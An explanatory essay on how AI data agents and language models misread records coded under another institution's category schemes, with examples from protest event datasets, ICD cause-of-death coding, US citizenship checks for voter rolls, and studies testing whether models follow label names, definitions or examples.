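# How AI agents misread data labelled under another institution's categories

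## Coded data and the agents that read it

Hospitals, police forces, statistical offices and companies usually sort cases into categories and store a short code for each case rather than a full description. Anyone who uses the records later has to know what the institution meant by each code. AI agents now do much of this reading. They are systems that run on a language model, choose their own steps, call tools and act on the results. They learned words like "protest" or "unemployed" from general text, but the institution that produced the data may have used those words in a narrower or wider sense.

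An invented record in a database of public gatherings reads *14 March 2026; Columbus; type 2; about 400 people*. Type 2 means "protest" in this database, and the 400 people had gathered to support the mayor. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project that records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person. CAMEO, a scheme that political scientists use to code events in the news, excludes them from its protest category. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) identifies this difference as a threat to research that accepts a model's definition of "protest" without checking it. An agent that counts this record as a protest for a user who works with CAMEO gives a wrong answer, even though the record contains no error.

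### What a scheme contains

A scheme is a set of categories with their codes, names, definitions and coding rules, kept by one institution. Official statisticians call it a classification and use the definition in the UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022). The categories are based on characteristics of a particular population of units, such as jobs or businesses. At each level of the scheme, the categories must be "mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive", so every unit in that population belongs to exactly one of them.

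A category's boundary depends on the categories around it. Halterman and Keith worked with the codebook of a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. A codebook is the document that gives a scheme's codes, names, definitions and coding rules. This one has one category for assassinations and another for assassinations by drone. They warn that a model given only the definition of "assassination" might put a drone strike in that category. The dependence is clearest in the leftover categories that make a scheme exhaustive. The International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, ISCO-08, has a group 2269 for "Health Professionals not Elsewhere Classified", and nobody can tell who belongs in it without checking the groups around it.

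The code, here 2269, is the string stored in the record. In many schemes its digits mark a place in a hierarchy (2269 sits under 226, "Other Health Professionals"), but otherwise the code has no meaning of its own. The label name is the word or phrase attached to the code. Under the UN guidelines, label names should be meaningful without further explanation and unique within the scheme, but another institution can use the same word.

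A category's definition states what belongs in it, and coding rules determine where to put cases that could fit several categories. The Pakistan codebook defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that turns violent. Under one of its coding rules, state forces cannot be a party to a riot, so when a mob beat police officers during a raid on a gambling den, the coders had to enter a "violent political demonstration". A reader who knew only the English word would have chosen "riot", and a reader who had read the definition but not the coding rules probably would have too. Hoffmann and Chamie (1999), in *Standard Statistical Classifications*, note that the custodians of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) regard the rules for its use as part of the classification, and run courses in them for doctors and nurses.

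Records also rarely state the unit classified or the edition used. ISCO classifies jobs, and the UN's industrial classification, ISIC, classifies the economic activities of establishments; neither classifies people. To classify a nurse at a car factory by industry, a statistician has to link the nurse to a main job and that job to the factory, which places the nurse in manufacturing, not health care. As for editions, the UN guidelines call for a new version when categories, structure or definitions change, but not necessarily when there are new case decisions or revised explanatory notes. Two records can therefore share a code and an edition even though the coders followed different instructions. The guidelines also don't require written definitions where the content seems self-explanatory, so for some categories an agent will find only a name.

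### Why institutions sort the same cases differently

Most of these differences have good reasons, because each scheme serves a purpose and often a law. The Harmonized System for traded goods is closely tied to customs regulations. ICD categories can determine what insurance covers. Hoffmann and Chamie observe that an insurer may compensate a suicide differently from an accident even when the immediate cause of death is the same. A scheme for insurers would therefore need to separate the two deaths, even though a scheme for clinicians could merge them without loss.

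Categories with the same name can also cover different populations. Four international classifications sort spending by purpose, one each for governments, non-profit institutions, households and producers, and all four have a category for education. For households it covers educational services bought for family members, while for governments it covers spending at the level of institutions. Hoffmann and Chamie stress that the goods and services involved are largely different. Even age can be defined differently. If one office works from year of birth and another from age at last birthday, an unemployment rate that divides the first office's count by the second's will be slightly off.

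Hoffmann and Chamie advise fully revising a classification only every 15 to 20 years, unless there is compelling evidence for an earlier revision, because each revision makes new data harder to compare with old data. The UN's industry and product classifications are moving towards their next revision, and the UN Statistical Commission expects a report on the work by 2028. Regional schemes add further variation. The European Union's industry classification adopted the divisions of ISIC's third revision and subdivided them further, while the makers of the North American one aimed for compatibility only at the two-digit level.

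A common standard will not make the problem go away, and Hoffmann and Chamie acknowledge its limits even as they argue for harmonisation. A custodian can satisfy some conflicting users by drawing finer distinctions than any of them needs, so that each can combine the categories in a different way. Other conflicts have no such solution, and the custodian has to put one group of users ahead of another. The group that loses out has good reason to keep a separate scheme. People also use schemes in settings their makers did not have in mind. A separate meeting paper, UN Statistics Division (2022), gives the example of a job-seeker who looks up occupations in a classification designed for official statistics. An agent that searches thousands of tables routinely uses classifications outside their intended settings.

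### Three kinds of reader

Software takes in a category in quite different ways, and what it can get wrong depends on which.

A predictor trained on a fixed list of codes does not receive the label names. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained one such predictor, Delphi-2M, on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. Delphi-2M forecasts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses. Its vocabulary consists of 1,258 tokens, nearly all of them top-level codes from the tenth revision of the ICD. Each token has a row of numbers, which training adjusts until earlier codes help to predict later ones. The model's representation of a code therefore summarises the ages at which the code appeared in the training records and the other codes that appeared with it.

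A code from outside the list has no such row. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, point out that this can happen within a single hospital if developers train a model on records in a standard vocabulary and then connect it to a live feed with local codes. Even one substance, paracetamol, may have a single code in American data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwanese insurance claims, according to *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025). A familiar code that the new hospital uses for something else is harder to notice than an unknown code, because it leaves no visible gap and the predictor processes it as though the old hospital had assigned it.

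A language model can make some sense of almost any label name, which is both a strength and a weakness. Halterman and Keith describe two ways this goes wrong. Researchers often give the model only a list of names, so it has to rely on their ordinary meanings. Or they supply the whole codebook and the model relies on ordinary meanings anyway. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested four open-source models on identifying what one political actor did to another. With label names alone, their mean macro-F1, a score that weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1, was 0.457 on the broad categories. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. The names evidently convey much of the scheme, which is part of the problem, because users have little reason to check answers that are often right.

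An agent depends on words, as the language model inside it does, but it also chooses the data. *Data Agents* (2026) uses the term for systems that discover, acquire, manage, process and analyse data by themselves. In the usual sequence, described by Koutras, Liu and colleagues in *Data Agents Need a Map* (2026), the agent retrieves candidate datasets, works out how to join or stack them, then writes and runs a program that answers the question. To do this, it has to decide what every column means. Koutras and colleagues call column names an unreliable guide, because publishers use different names for the same attribute and the same name for different attributes. Most agents discard this knowledge afterwards and work it out again for the next question.

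Companies already rely heavily on such systems. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* that Uber's handles over 1.2 million queries a month. OpenAI's works over about 70,000 datasets. In *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) quote a colleague who spends hours telling similar tables apart because only some count logged-out users. They write that without enough context, even a strong model can get user counts badly wrong or misinterpret internal terms. Official statistics are also becoming accessible to AI models. FedScoop reports that the US Census Bureau has released a server that lets people connect their models to its data, and the tools in Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent* let an agent fetch, for example, life expectancy for every country in South America.

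Giving an agent access to data does not ensure that it understands them. *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes machine-readable data, which American law already requires, from machine-understandable data. Piela of Statistics Finland, in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Official Statistics and AI-Mediated Use*, warns of agents that run "technically valid but statistically wrong queries". Nobody seems to have a separate figure for how often misread categories cause errors. Koutras and colleagues, citing *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026), attribute more than 60% of a strong coding agent's failures to "semantic misinterpretation". That figure also includes mismatched identifiers and poor proxies for what the question asked, so the share due to categories must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

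### What counts as a misreading

When an agent uses data that someone else coded, two category schemes apply. The coders used the source scheme, and the agent reads the data, or must report them, in terms of the receiving scheme. An agent misreads a record when it places the record in receiving category *t* because the source label suggests *t*, even though *t*'s own rules would exclude it.

The definition applies to each record separately. If the crowd in Columbus had marched against a new bylaw, the event would have counted as a protest in both the source database and CAMEO, and an agent that matched the two categories by name would have been right by luck. The number of misreadings therefore depends on which cases are in the data as well as on how the categories differ. Wrongly leaving a record out of a category can also be a misreading. Because the receiving categories are jointly exhaustive,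 a record left out of its proper category has gone into another one, and if the agent put it there because of a label's name, the agent has misread it.

The word "because" narrows the definition further. Koutras and colleagues describe a join between support cases and customer accounts in which only 55% of the identifiers match, since some carry a # prefix. An agent that overlooks the prefix loses rows without warning and may well give a wrong answer, but it has not misread a category. The definition also requires a receiving category, *t*, with rules. Piela's example question, "How has youth unemployment developed in recent years?", leaves both the age group and the concept of unemployment undefined. Until somebody defines them, there is no receiving category to misread, and the risk is that the agent chooses the definitions without saying so.

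Three other things can spoil a count of protests, or seem to:

| What happened | Example from the gatherings database | Is the source code right? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The agent reports the rally for the mayor as a CAMEO protest | Yes | Read the record again under the receiving rules |
| Coder's mistake | A clerk enters type 2 for a crowd leaving a football match | No | Correct the record |
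| Change in the world | More people protest this year than last | Yes | Nothing; the count ought to rise |
| Falsified data | An official knowingly enters a protest as a street festival | No | Investigate the source |

Any of these can appear to the user as the same surprising number, and several can occur together. The source institution's quality checks help with clerks' errors and sometimes with fraud, but they cannot catch a misreading, because the record passes every test under its own scheme. A change of categories is also hard to tell from a change in the world. Hoffmann and Chamie conceded in 1999 that statisticians had few clear criteria for separating the effect of a modified classification from everything else that changes a figure.

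Statisticians convert data between classification schemes using correspondence tables, also called crosswalks or concordances, which link each category in one scheme to the category or categories in the other that cover the same cases. When a category splits among several, the code alone is not enough to determine where a record belongs, and converting totals requires conversion weights, the shares of cases that go to each new category.

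Computer scientists more often work with ontologies, which are schemes written in formal logic so that a program can derive consequences and find contradictions. For example, if every riot is violent and no vigil is, the program can infer that an event entered as both is an error. Two ontologies are connected through an alignment, a set of links that mark which concepts are equivalent, broader or narrower. This use of the term is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values.

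## How categories with the same name differ between institutions

Linking two schemes requires knowing how their categories differ. Two institutions can define a category the same way but differ on what counts as one case or how often to update the field. Eight kinds of mismatch come up repeatedly: boundary, edition, level of detail, coding rule, unit or population, measurement unit, the meaning of blanks, and the purpose and upkeep of a field.

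### Boundaries and editions

The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0*, which apply to data from 2021 to 2024, cover public gatherings that express either a grievance against a political target or support for one. Campaign rallies count if they are free and open to everyone. In CAMEO, civilian action in support of the target belongs under category 05, diplomatic cooperation, according to the usage notes in Parus Analytics' *14*, an undated web edition of CAMEO's protest category. This may be because CAMEO was developed for research on third-party mediation, according to Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook*, and a mediator needs to know whether a crowd is hostile or friendly.

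CAMEO's protest category, by contrast, includes labour strikes, under code 143 for strikes and boycotts, while the Consortium no longer collects them. It recorded strikes and workers' pickets until the end of March 2023, then stopped because a project at Cornell University was already tracking them. It still records rallies in support of strikers. Neither category contains the other, so an agent converting Consortium data to CAMEO's protest category would have to remove the support rallies and also get the missing strikes from another source.

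"Protest" also has two meanings within the Consortium's own guidelines. It is shorthand for everything the project collects and, since 2022, the name of one event type. That type covers crowds that object to a person or organisation near the gathering point, or to a recent event. Crowds that display their demands to passers-by are "demonstrations", and crowds that mainly address each other are "rallies". An agent that filters the type column for "protest" would correctly leave out the mayor's supporters in Columbus, but it would also miss many marches and demonstrations that CAMEO counts.

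Other projects require a minimum number of participants. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, by Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), describes a gathering of about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. The gathering counts as a protest in ACLED, a dataset of conflict events that requires at least three participants, but not in the Mass Mobilization data, which require fifty. The Consortium has no minimum. The Mass Mobilization project's *MM codebook* also excludes party rallies before elections.

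Mamaev and colleagues had three language models apply five published definitions of protest to the same 3,249 texts. The share of texts counted as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%, depending on the definition and the model. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline cases, so the range would probably be narrower in ordinary news coverage. The order of the definitions from strictest to loosest was the same for all three models.

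Two of those definitions came from the Consortium, one from 2021 and one from 2024. Using the 2024 definition instead of the 2021 one reduced the share of texts that counted as protests from 68.6% to 61.3% with the model Gemma 4 31B and from 66.1% to 57.6% with Qwen 3.6 27B. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share fell only from 72.0% to 70.3%, a change barely distinguishable from zero. One text whose classification changed described dozens of nurses picketing a hospital over staffing and pay.

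An agent that charts the Consortium's events before and after April 2023 would therefore show a fall caused by the change in coding rules rather than by a drop in activity. The release notes suggest removing earlier records whose type field contains only "strike" or certain combinations such as "strike; picket". But coders had also entered some student climate demonstrations as strikes, so the filter needs an exception for left-wing events with an environment tag. An agent might miss this advice if it reads only the description that the Crowd Counting Consortium publishes alongside its data files, which still lists strikes among the contents and gives no cut-off date. The rules may also have changed since then. Harvard Kennedy School's *Crowd Counting Consortium* page lists a third phase of data from 2025, and a public repository, nealcaren's *ccc 2025*, contains separate guidelines for it.

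### Detail and coding rules

The direction of conversion matters when one scheme is more detailed than another. The United States began to code deaths under the tenth revision of the ICD in 1999. In *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) note that the ninth revision had one code for a heart attack (410), while the tenth has six, which specify the site of the damage. An agent can add the counts for the six codes to recover the old category, but it cannot divide an old total among them, because the old code does not record the site. For essential hypertension, by contrast, the tenth revision replaced three codes with one.

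Some categories overlap without either containing the other. The ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases grouped transport accidents by the vehicle involved, while the tenth groups them by the injured person, such as a pedestrian or a motorcycle rider. Adding categories together does not make the two revisions match, because each old group contains several kinds of victim and each new group several kinds of vehicle.

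Coding rules can change which category a case is counted under, even when the category's name and definition stay the same. On a US death certificate, the doctor writes the immediate cause of death on line (a) and works backwards on the lines below, so the lowest line used should hold the condition that started the chain. Statisticians call this condition the underlying cause of death and usually count the death under it.

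Suppose a doctor enters stomach cancer on line (a) of a death certificate and breast cancer on line (b). Under ICD-9, the coder selects breast cancer because it is on the lowest line. Under ICD-10, the coder ignores the order. Neither the stomach nor the breast is on the list of sites to which cancers commonly spread, so the coder treats both as places where a cancer began and assigns the death to C97, the code for cancers of multiple independent primary sites. Organs in the same system are an exception. If stomach cancer is entered above gallbladder cancer, the ICD-10 coder assigns C26.9, for ill-defined sites within the digestive system, whereas the ICD-9 coder selects gallbladder cancer.

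The woman in the first example had the same breast cancer under both revisions, but only one counts her as a breast cancer death. The revisions have different rules for choosing the cause of death when a certificate lists several conditions, so comparing their breast cancer categories would not reveal why the counts differ. Another change in those rules had a far larger effect on the count of pneumonia deaths.

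### Units, numbers and blanks

Two projects that agree on what a protest is may still count protests differently. In the Consortium's data, each row represents a particular set of people gathering over shared grievances in one place on one date. A five-day occupation gets five rows, but a march through three towns gets only one. If two groups set out separately and merge on the way, each gets its own row. The number of rows therefore measures something different from the number of protest campaigns, although a user could easily call both "protests".

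The population a category covers can also change. ICD-9 had one code for deaths at any age from uremia, a build-up of waste in the blood. ICD-10 codes uremia deaths in the first 28 days of life as P96.0 and the rest as N19. An agent that matches the old code to N19 by name omits newborn deaths from the ICD-10 count.

Numeric columns also involve a kind of categorisation, because someone has to choose the unit. The Consortium records crowds as numbers of people, but many of its sources give only words, so its coders enter "dozens" as 24 and "hundreds" as 200. A 200 in the data may be a careful count or a reporter's vague impression, and only the neighbouring text column shows which. A political-science dataset on democracy protests instead has one variable for the largest rally's share of the national population and another that sorts crowds into size bands. A 5 in the size-band variable means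 a million people or more, not five people as it would in the Consortium's column.

A blank can mean zero, an unknown amount or an event that has not happened yet. The Consortium's coders leave the injuries field empty when no injuries were reported, so reading that blank as zero is reasonable. They leave the crowd-size fields empty when no source gives a figure. They leave all of these fields empty for a planned event until it takes place.

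The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Monthly Review* (2021) reports 980 events for February 2021, with 29,000 to 35,000 participants. About half the events had no crowd size, and the participant total counted each of those as zero. Dividing participants by events gives an average crowd of 30 to 36 people, but leaving out the events without a crowd size roughly doubles that average.

### Purpose and upkeep: citizenship records and the voter rolls

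An institution maintains a field for its own purposes, so an entry can be good enough for those purposes but too out of date for others. In the United States, officials questioned the voter registrations of some citizens because a citizenship field had out-of-date entries.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) holds citizenship information to help administer benefits. Many immigrants receive a Social Security number years before they naturalise. CBPP, a research institute that opposed the new use of the records, describes the history of the citizenship field in *Trump Administration's Legally Dubious Misuse of Social Security Data*. The agency did not collect citizenship consistently until 1981. Until 2024 it updated a naturalised citizen's entry only when that person brought documents to a local office, and nobody had to do so before replacing a card or claiming benefits. The agency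 then began receiving automatic updates from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but the Trump administration suspended the arrangement in March 2025.

About a quarter of the records contain no citizenship entry. The SSA has long warned that its data on people who do not receive benefits "do not provide definitive information on U.S. citizenship". An entry listing someone as a noncitizen therefore often means only that the person was not yet a citizen when the record was last updated.

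Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a DHS system that has helped agencies check applicants for public benefits since 1986. In 2025 the government turned it into a tool for checking voters. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes the process. A state uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers, individually or in bulk. SAVE passes them to the SSA, which looks for matching records and returns the citizenship status to DHS. SAVE then either confirms that a person is a citizen or asks the state for more information. If it still cannot confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof. SAVE is an automated matching system, not an AI agent, but an agent with access to the same citizenship field could make the same mistake.

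In November 2025, officials in Boone County, Missouri, received a list of 74 registered voters whom SAVE had flagged as potential noncitizens. The second person listed had registered at his own naturalisation ceremony with help from the county clerk's staff, whose initials were on the form. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica report that more than half of the 74 were citizens. A revised list in January had 33 names. In St. Louis County, the number fell from 691 to 133. Missouri had already told its counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting, before anyone had confirmed the results.

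Boone County's error rate was not typical. In Texas, SAVE flagged 2,724 people out of more than 18 million, and in the 97 counties that supplied figures, just over 5% of those flagged proved to be citizens. That figure is a minimum, since some citizens probably never answered the letter. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* describes one flagged citizen, Anthony Nel, who came from South Africa as a child, became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised, and had a US passport. His county cancelled his registration because he had not shown proof of citizenship within 30 days. SAVE also correctly flagged some ineligible people, including some who had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens.

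The agencies have acknowledged several of the weaknesses. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE, warns in a fact sheet that the system may fail to confirm the citizenship of people who acquired it through their parents, NPR reports. DHS says in a privacy assessment that misspelt names and incomplete information can produce wrong results, and that searches by Social Security number do not get the second and third rounds of review that other searches can. A USCIS employee told Missouri that some of DHS's most accurate citizenship records could not yet be searched without an immigration number, which officials cannot always find.

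USCIS nevertheless calls SAVE secure and reliable. It told Congress that the system was 98% accurate in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and it lowered its target from 99% to 97%. According to The Washington Times (2026), these figures cover only the manual checks that employees do after the automated search. They do not measure the share of flagged voters who are citizens, which can be high even when the system is right about almost everyone. A tool that wrongly flagged one citizen in every 10,000 on a roll of 18 million would produce about 1,800 false flags, two-thirds as many flags as Texas received.

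Brian Broderick, the USCIS official in charge of verification, defended the tool by telling the two newsrooms that SAVE confirms citizenship where it can and otherwise leaves the decision to the states. On this view, the states made the mistake by treating "not confirmed as a citizen" as "probably not a citizen". Utah's results show how much those two categories differ. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, an article from FactCheck.org, reports that the state ran 71,314 unresolved registrations through SAVE and was left with 8,836 possible noncitizens. Staff reviewed the files and reduced the number to 486. The state eventually confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted.

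Broderick's defence is partly persuasive, but the states did not invent the second reading. USCIS's own results had identified citizens as noncitizens, and in November 2025 the agency wrote to Missouri and four other states to correct those results.

The courts have dealt mainly with privacy. On 22 June 2026, a federal judge ruled that the modified system was unlawful and blocked its use (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). On 4 September, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. On 25 September, the Supreme Court suspended the ruling by six votes to three, according to *The Court's Stay Puts a Flawed Citizenship Machine Back* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article critical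 of the decision. States could use SAVE again while the appeal continued. The order did not settle whether the system is lawful or whether the SSA's field is suitable for checking voters.

The SAVE America Act would make the tool compulsory by requiring every state to submit its voter list. The bill had passed the House and was before the Senate in March 2026.

### What a codebook can reveal

An agent could find most of these mismatches by reading, though they are often documented somewhere other than the category's definition.

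| Mismatch | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A rally for a mayor counts for the Consortium but not for CAMEO | Definitions and usage notes |
| Edition | The Consortium drops strikes in April 2023 | Release notes |
| Level of detail | One heart-attack code becomes six | The two lists of codes |
| Coding rule | Stomach cancer above breast cancer on a certificate | Instructions for coders |
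| Unit or population | A five-day occupation takes up five rows | Instructions for creating a record |
| Measurement unit | A crowd of "hundreds" becomes 200 | Instructions for the field |
| Meaning of blanks | An empty crowd size means unknown | Instructions for the field, and notes on how totals treat blanks |
| Purpose and upkeep | The SSA's citizenship entry predates naturalisation | Agency statements, audits and people who work with the records |

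Written rules also don't fully show how data was labelled. Before 2022, the Consortium's coders chose event types without the current definitions, and according to an appendix to the guidelines, the types are still not clearly defined. Under the guidelines, coders judging whether a crowd is left-wing or right-wing should follow past practice and ask the project's leaders if in doubt. An agent cannot reconstruct those conversations from the codebook. The ICD's rules also don't show how often doctors enter the causes of death in the wrong order, which Anderson and colleagues list among the common errors on death certificates.

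Differences in upkeep are the hardest to discover from a codebook, because upkeep can change while the documentation stays the same. When the government suspended the automatic updates in March 2025, the SSA's citizenship field became less reliable for new citizens, but its codes and definitions did not have to change. An agent that searched beyond the codebook could have found the SSA's warning about its data, but it could not have recognised the initials on a registration form in Boone County.

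## Whether a language model follows a label's name, definition or examples

When a language model uses a codebook to sort a text into a category, it can draw on what it learned in training about the category's name, on the written definition in its prompt, and on any labelled examples there. Usually all three lead to the same answer. If a crowd marches on a town hall over a tax, the word "protest" fits, most published definitions of protest cover the event, and coders will have given similar reports that label. A correct answer of "protest" therefore doesn't show which of the three the model relied on.

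Whether a model follows a label's name, definition or examples matters when the institution's definition differs from ordinary usage. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) distinguishes three levels of detail for specifying a category: the name alone, a general dictionary definition, and a definition written for one purpose, such as ACLED's, which requires at least three participants. When people did the coding, researchers had to write detailed definitions because coders asked whether strikes counted or how many people had to be present. A language model returns plausible labels from the word "protest" alone, without these clarifications.

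### What accuracy does not show

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, by He, shows that many of the labels models assign can change while their accuracy stays almost the same. Four open-source models coded 312 reports of political events with a detailed codebook, then coded them again with the entries in reverse order but the names and definitions unchanged. Average accuracy was 0.619 the first time and 0.625 the second, but 21.2% of the answers were different.

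In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith propose seven tests for problems of this kind. Four need no human labels, so a researcher can run them before any coding begins.

| Test | What the researcher does | Needs human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Checks that the model returns only labels from the codebook | No |
| Definition recovery | Pastes in a definition word for word and asks for its label | No |
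| Codebook examples | Pastes in the codebook's own examples and asks for their labels | No |
| Order | Reverses or shuffles the entries and compares the answers | No |
| Exclusion rule | Adds an arbitrary exception to a category | Yes |
| Generic labels | Replaces the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Yes |
| Swapped labels | Moves the names to other definitions | Yes |

To test an arbitrary exception, Halterman and Keith added a note that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it must answer correctly with both additions, with each one alone and with neither.

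The tests used the codebook on political violence in Pakistan and four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Three of the models did well on the first three tests, but all four were sensitive to order. Only Mistral-7B and Llama-8B went on to the remaining tests. Both did poorly on the elephant test and scored lower with generic or swapped labels. They were evidently much better at finding a definition in a prompt than at applying it.

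Mistral-7B's score mostly fell as Halterman and Keith removed parts of the codebook one after another, but it rose when they removed the definitions after the clarifications and examples. They also read a sample of answers by hand. In one, Mistral-7B labelled a sentence about education funding as welfare, although the welfare entry excludes education. In another, it labelled an event a "rally" although the event met the definition of a demonstration, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence of the news report.

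### Moving the definitions to other names

The most direct way to test whether a model follows a label's name or its definition is to pair the name with another label's definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, and call the method a counterfactual audit. They took documents that human coders had already labelled and rearranged the codebook so that every definition stood under a different name. The definition of a march, for example, might stand under "rally". They then asked the model to label the documents using the changed codebook.

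In the paper's notation, definition *d*ⱼ moves from its own label ℓⱼ to another label, ℓ_π(j). The rearrangement π leaves no definition in its old place. If human coders put a document in category *j*, there are four possible outcomes:

- The model answers ℓ_π(j), so the answer follows the definition.
- It answers ℓⱼ, so the answer follows the original pairing of names and definitions.
- It answers with some other label from the codebook.
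- It gives an answer that matches no label.

The share of answers in the first group is the model's definition adherence. Mishra and colleagues used three datasets: news reports from the Crowd Counting Consortium, the reports of violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. For each, they ran ten rearrangements on 1,000 documents. Mistral-7B produced these averages:

| Data | Labels | Definition | Original | Other label | Invalid |
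|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Picking one of the eight protest labels at random would have matched the reassigned definition 12.5% of the time, so Mistral-7B's 10.75% is no evidence that it used the new pairing. On the other two datasets, the model did slightly better than chance.

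The large share of other labels is harder to interpret. A model could follow the definitions in the rearranged codebook but mistake a march for a demonstration. It would then return the name now paired with the definition of a demonstration, which the audit would usually count as "other". Such mistakes are probably common, since Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistani data was only about 0.55 even with the codebook intact. (Weighted F1 has a maximum of 1 and gives common categories more weight.) But they don't explain why, on every dataset, more answers matched the original pairing than matched the definitions.

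A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, also followed the original pairing more often than the definition. In a smaller run with 200 documents per dataset and one rearrangement, it followed the definition 24.5% of the time and the original pairing 57.0% of the time on the protest data. On the manifestos, it never followed the definition and followed the original pairing for 49.5% of the sentences.

He had run a similar test with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Measured against the reassigned names, their average weighted F1 was between 0.064 and 0.191, depending on how the prompt presented the codebook. In one case, the shuffled codebook assigned the name AID to the definition of a threat. Given the text "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree", the model answered THREATEN instead of AID.

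The names may not fully explain these low scores. The general instructions and some of the definitions in He's prompts still used the old names, so the models received contradictory guidance. The audit by Mishra and colleagues probably has a milder form of the same problem, because they changed the labels but not the text of the entries. The Pakistani entry for riots still begins "A riot is a violent clash", even under a different label.

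He also replaced the names with neutral placeholders. The models' accuracy was then between 0.519 and 0.625 with prompts that included definitions, not far below their usual 0.61 to 0.64. It was 0.152 with a prompt that had examples but no definitions. Small models can evidently use a definition reasonably well when the label has no familiar name.

### The answer key behind GPT-4's score

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt, which seems at first to contradict these results. They tried every possible arrangement of names and definitions on four datasets. One of these, e-SNLI, asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4 scored 0.83 on it with the correct definitions and an average of 0.74 with swapped ones, measured by the Matthews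 correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the answers match the key perfectly and about 0 for guesses.

Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on the answer key. GPT-4 followed the swapped definitions almost as well as the correct ones if the key was changed to match them, but it mostly ignored the swap if the key kept the original labels.

The paper never describes changing the answer key to match the swapped definitions. Its introduction says that LLaMA-3 "misclassifies" a neutral pair of sentences after a swap, but the figure's caption says that the model chose the label that carried the neutral definition. Following a swapped definition therefore seems to have counted as an error, so the answer key must have used the original labels. With that key, and if the three labels were equally common, a model that followed every swapped definition would score about −0.2 on average.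 GPT-4's score of 0.74 is then strong evidence that it kept to the labels' familiar meanings.

GPT-4's scores fell much further on the other three datasets, which cover mental health, hate speech and fact-checking. On the mental health posts, the score dropped from 0.35 to 0.17. The swapped definitions clearly changed its answers there, but a lower score against the original labels does not show that GPT-4 followed the new definitions.

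In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave the models plainly false definitions. One defined "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. On e-SNLI, GPT-4 identified the inconsistency and declined to answer, while the three smaller models answered anyway. Declining would be useful in an agent with a faulty codebook, but GPT-4 did not do it consistently. It answered on the other three datasets and in the swapping test, where some arrangements paired "contradiction" with much the same false definition.

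### What fine-tuning and examples change

The usual remedy for poor results is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on documents that people have labelled. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistani data from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. To test whether such gains come from following the definitions more closely, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets and repeated the audit with the same rearranged codebooks.

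Scores with the normal codebook improved in all six cases, and agreement with the original pairing rose by between 4.63 and 29.44 percentage points. Definition adherence fell for both models on the protest data and showed no clear change in three other cases. It rose only for Llama on the manifestos, by 1.96 points, compared with a 4.63-point rise in agreement with the original pairing. These results make sense because each name has the same meaning throughout the training data. A model can reduce its errors by learning which names the coders gave to which texts, and nothing in the training penalises it for ignoring the definition.

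Labelled examples in the prompt also raise scores. For each new document, Mishra and colleagues put the 8 to 20 most similar training examples in the prompt. Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.548 to 0.774 on the Pakistani data and from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos. But a program that returned the most common label among the same examples, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of those gains. The examples helped mainly because similar texts tend to have the same label.

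The researchers then swapped the labels "protest" and "rally" on the examples without changing the texts. When the prompt contained only the examples, 64% of the documents that Mistral-7B had labelled "protest" or "rally" switched to the other label. Adding the correct codebook to the prompt reduced this to 44%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the codebook reduced the rate from 69% to 20%. On the Pakistani data, where the researchers swapped "assassination" and "terrorism", it reduced the rate for Llama-3.3-70B only from 89% to 79%.

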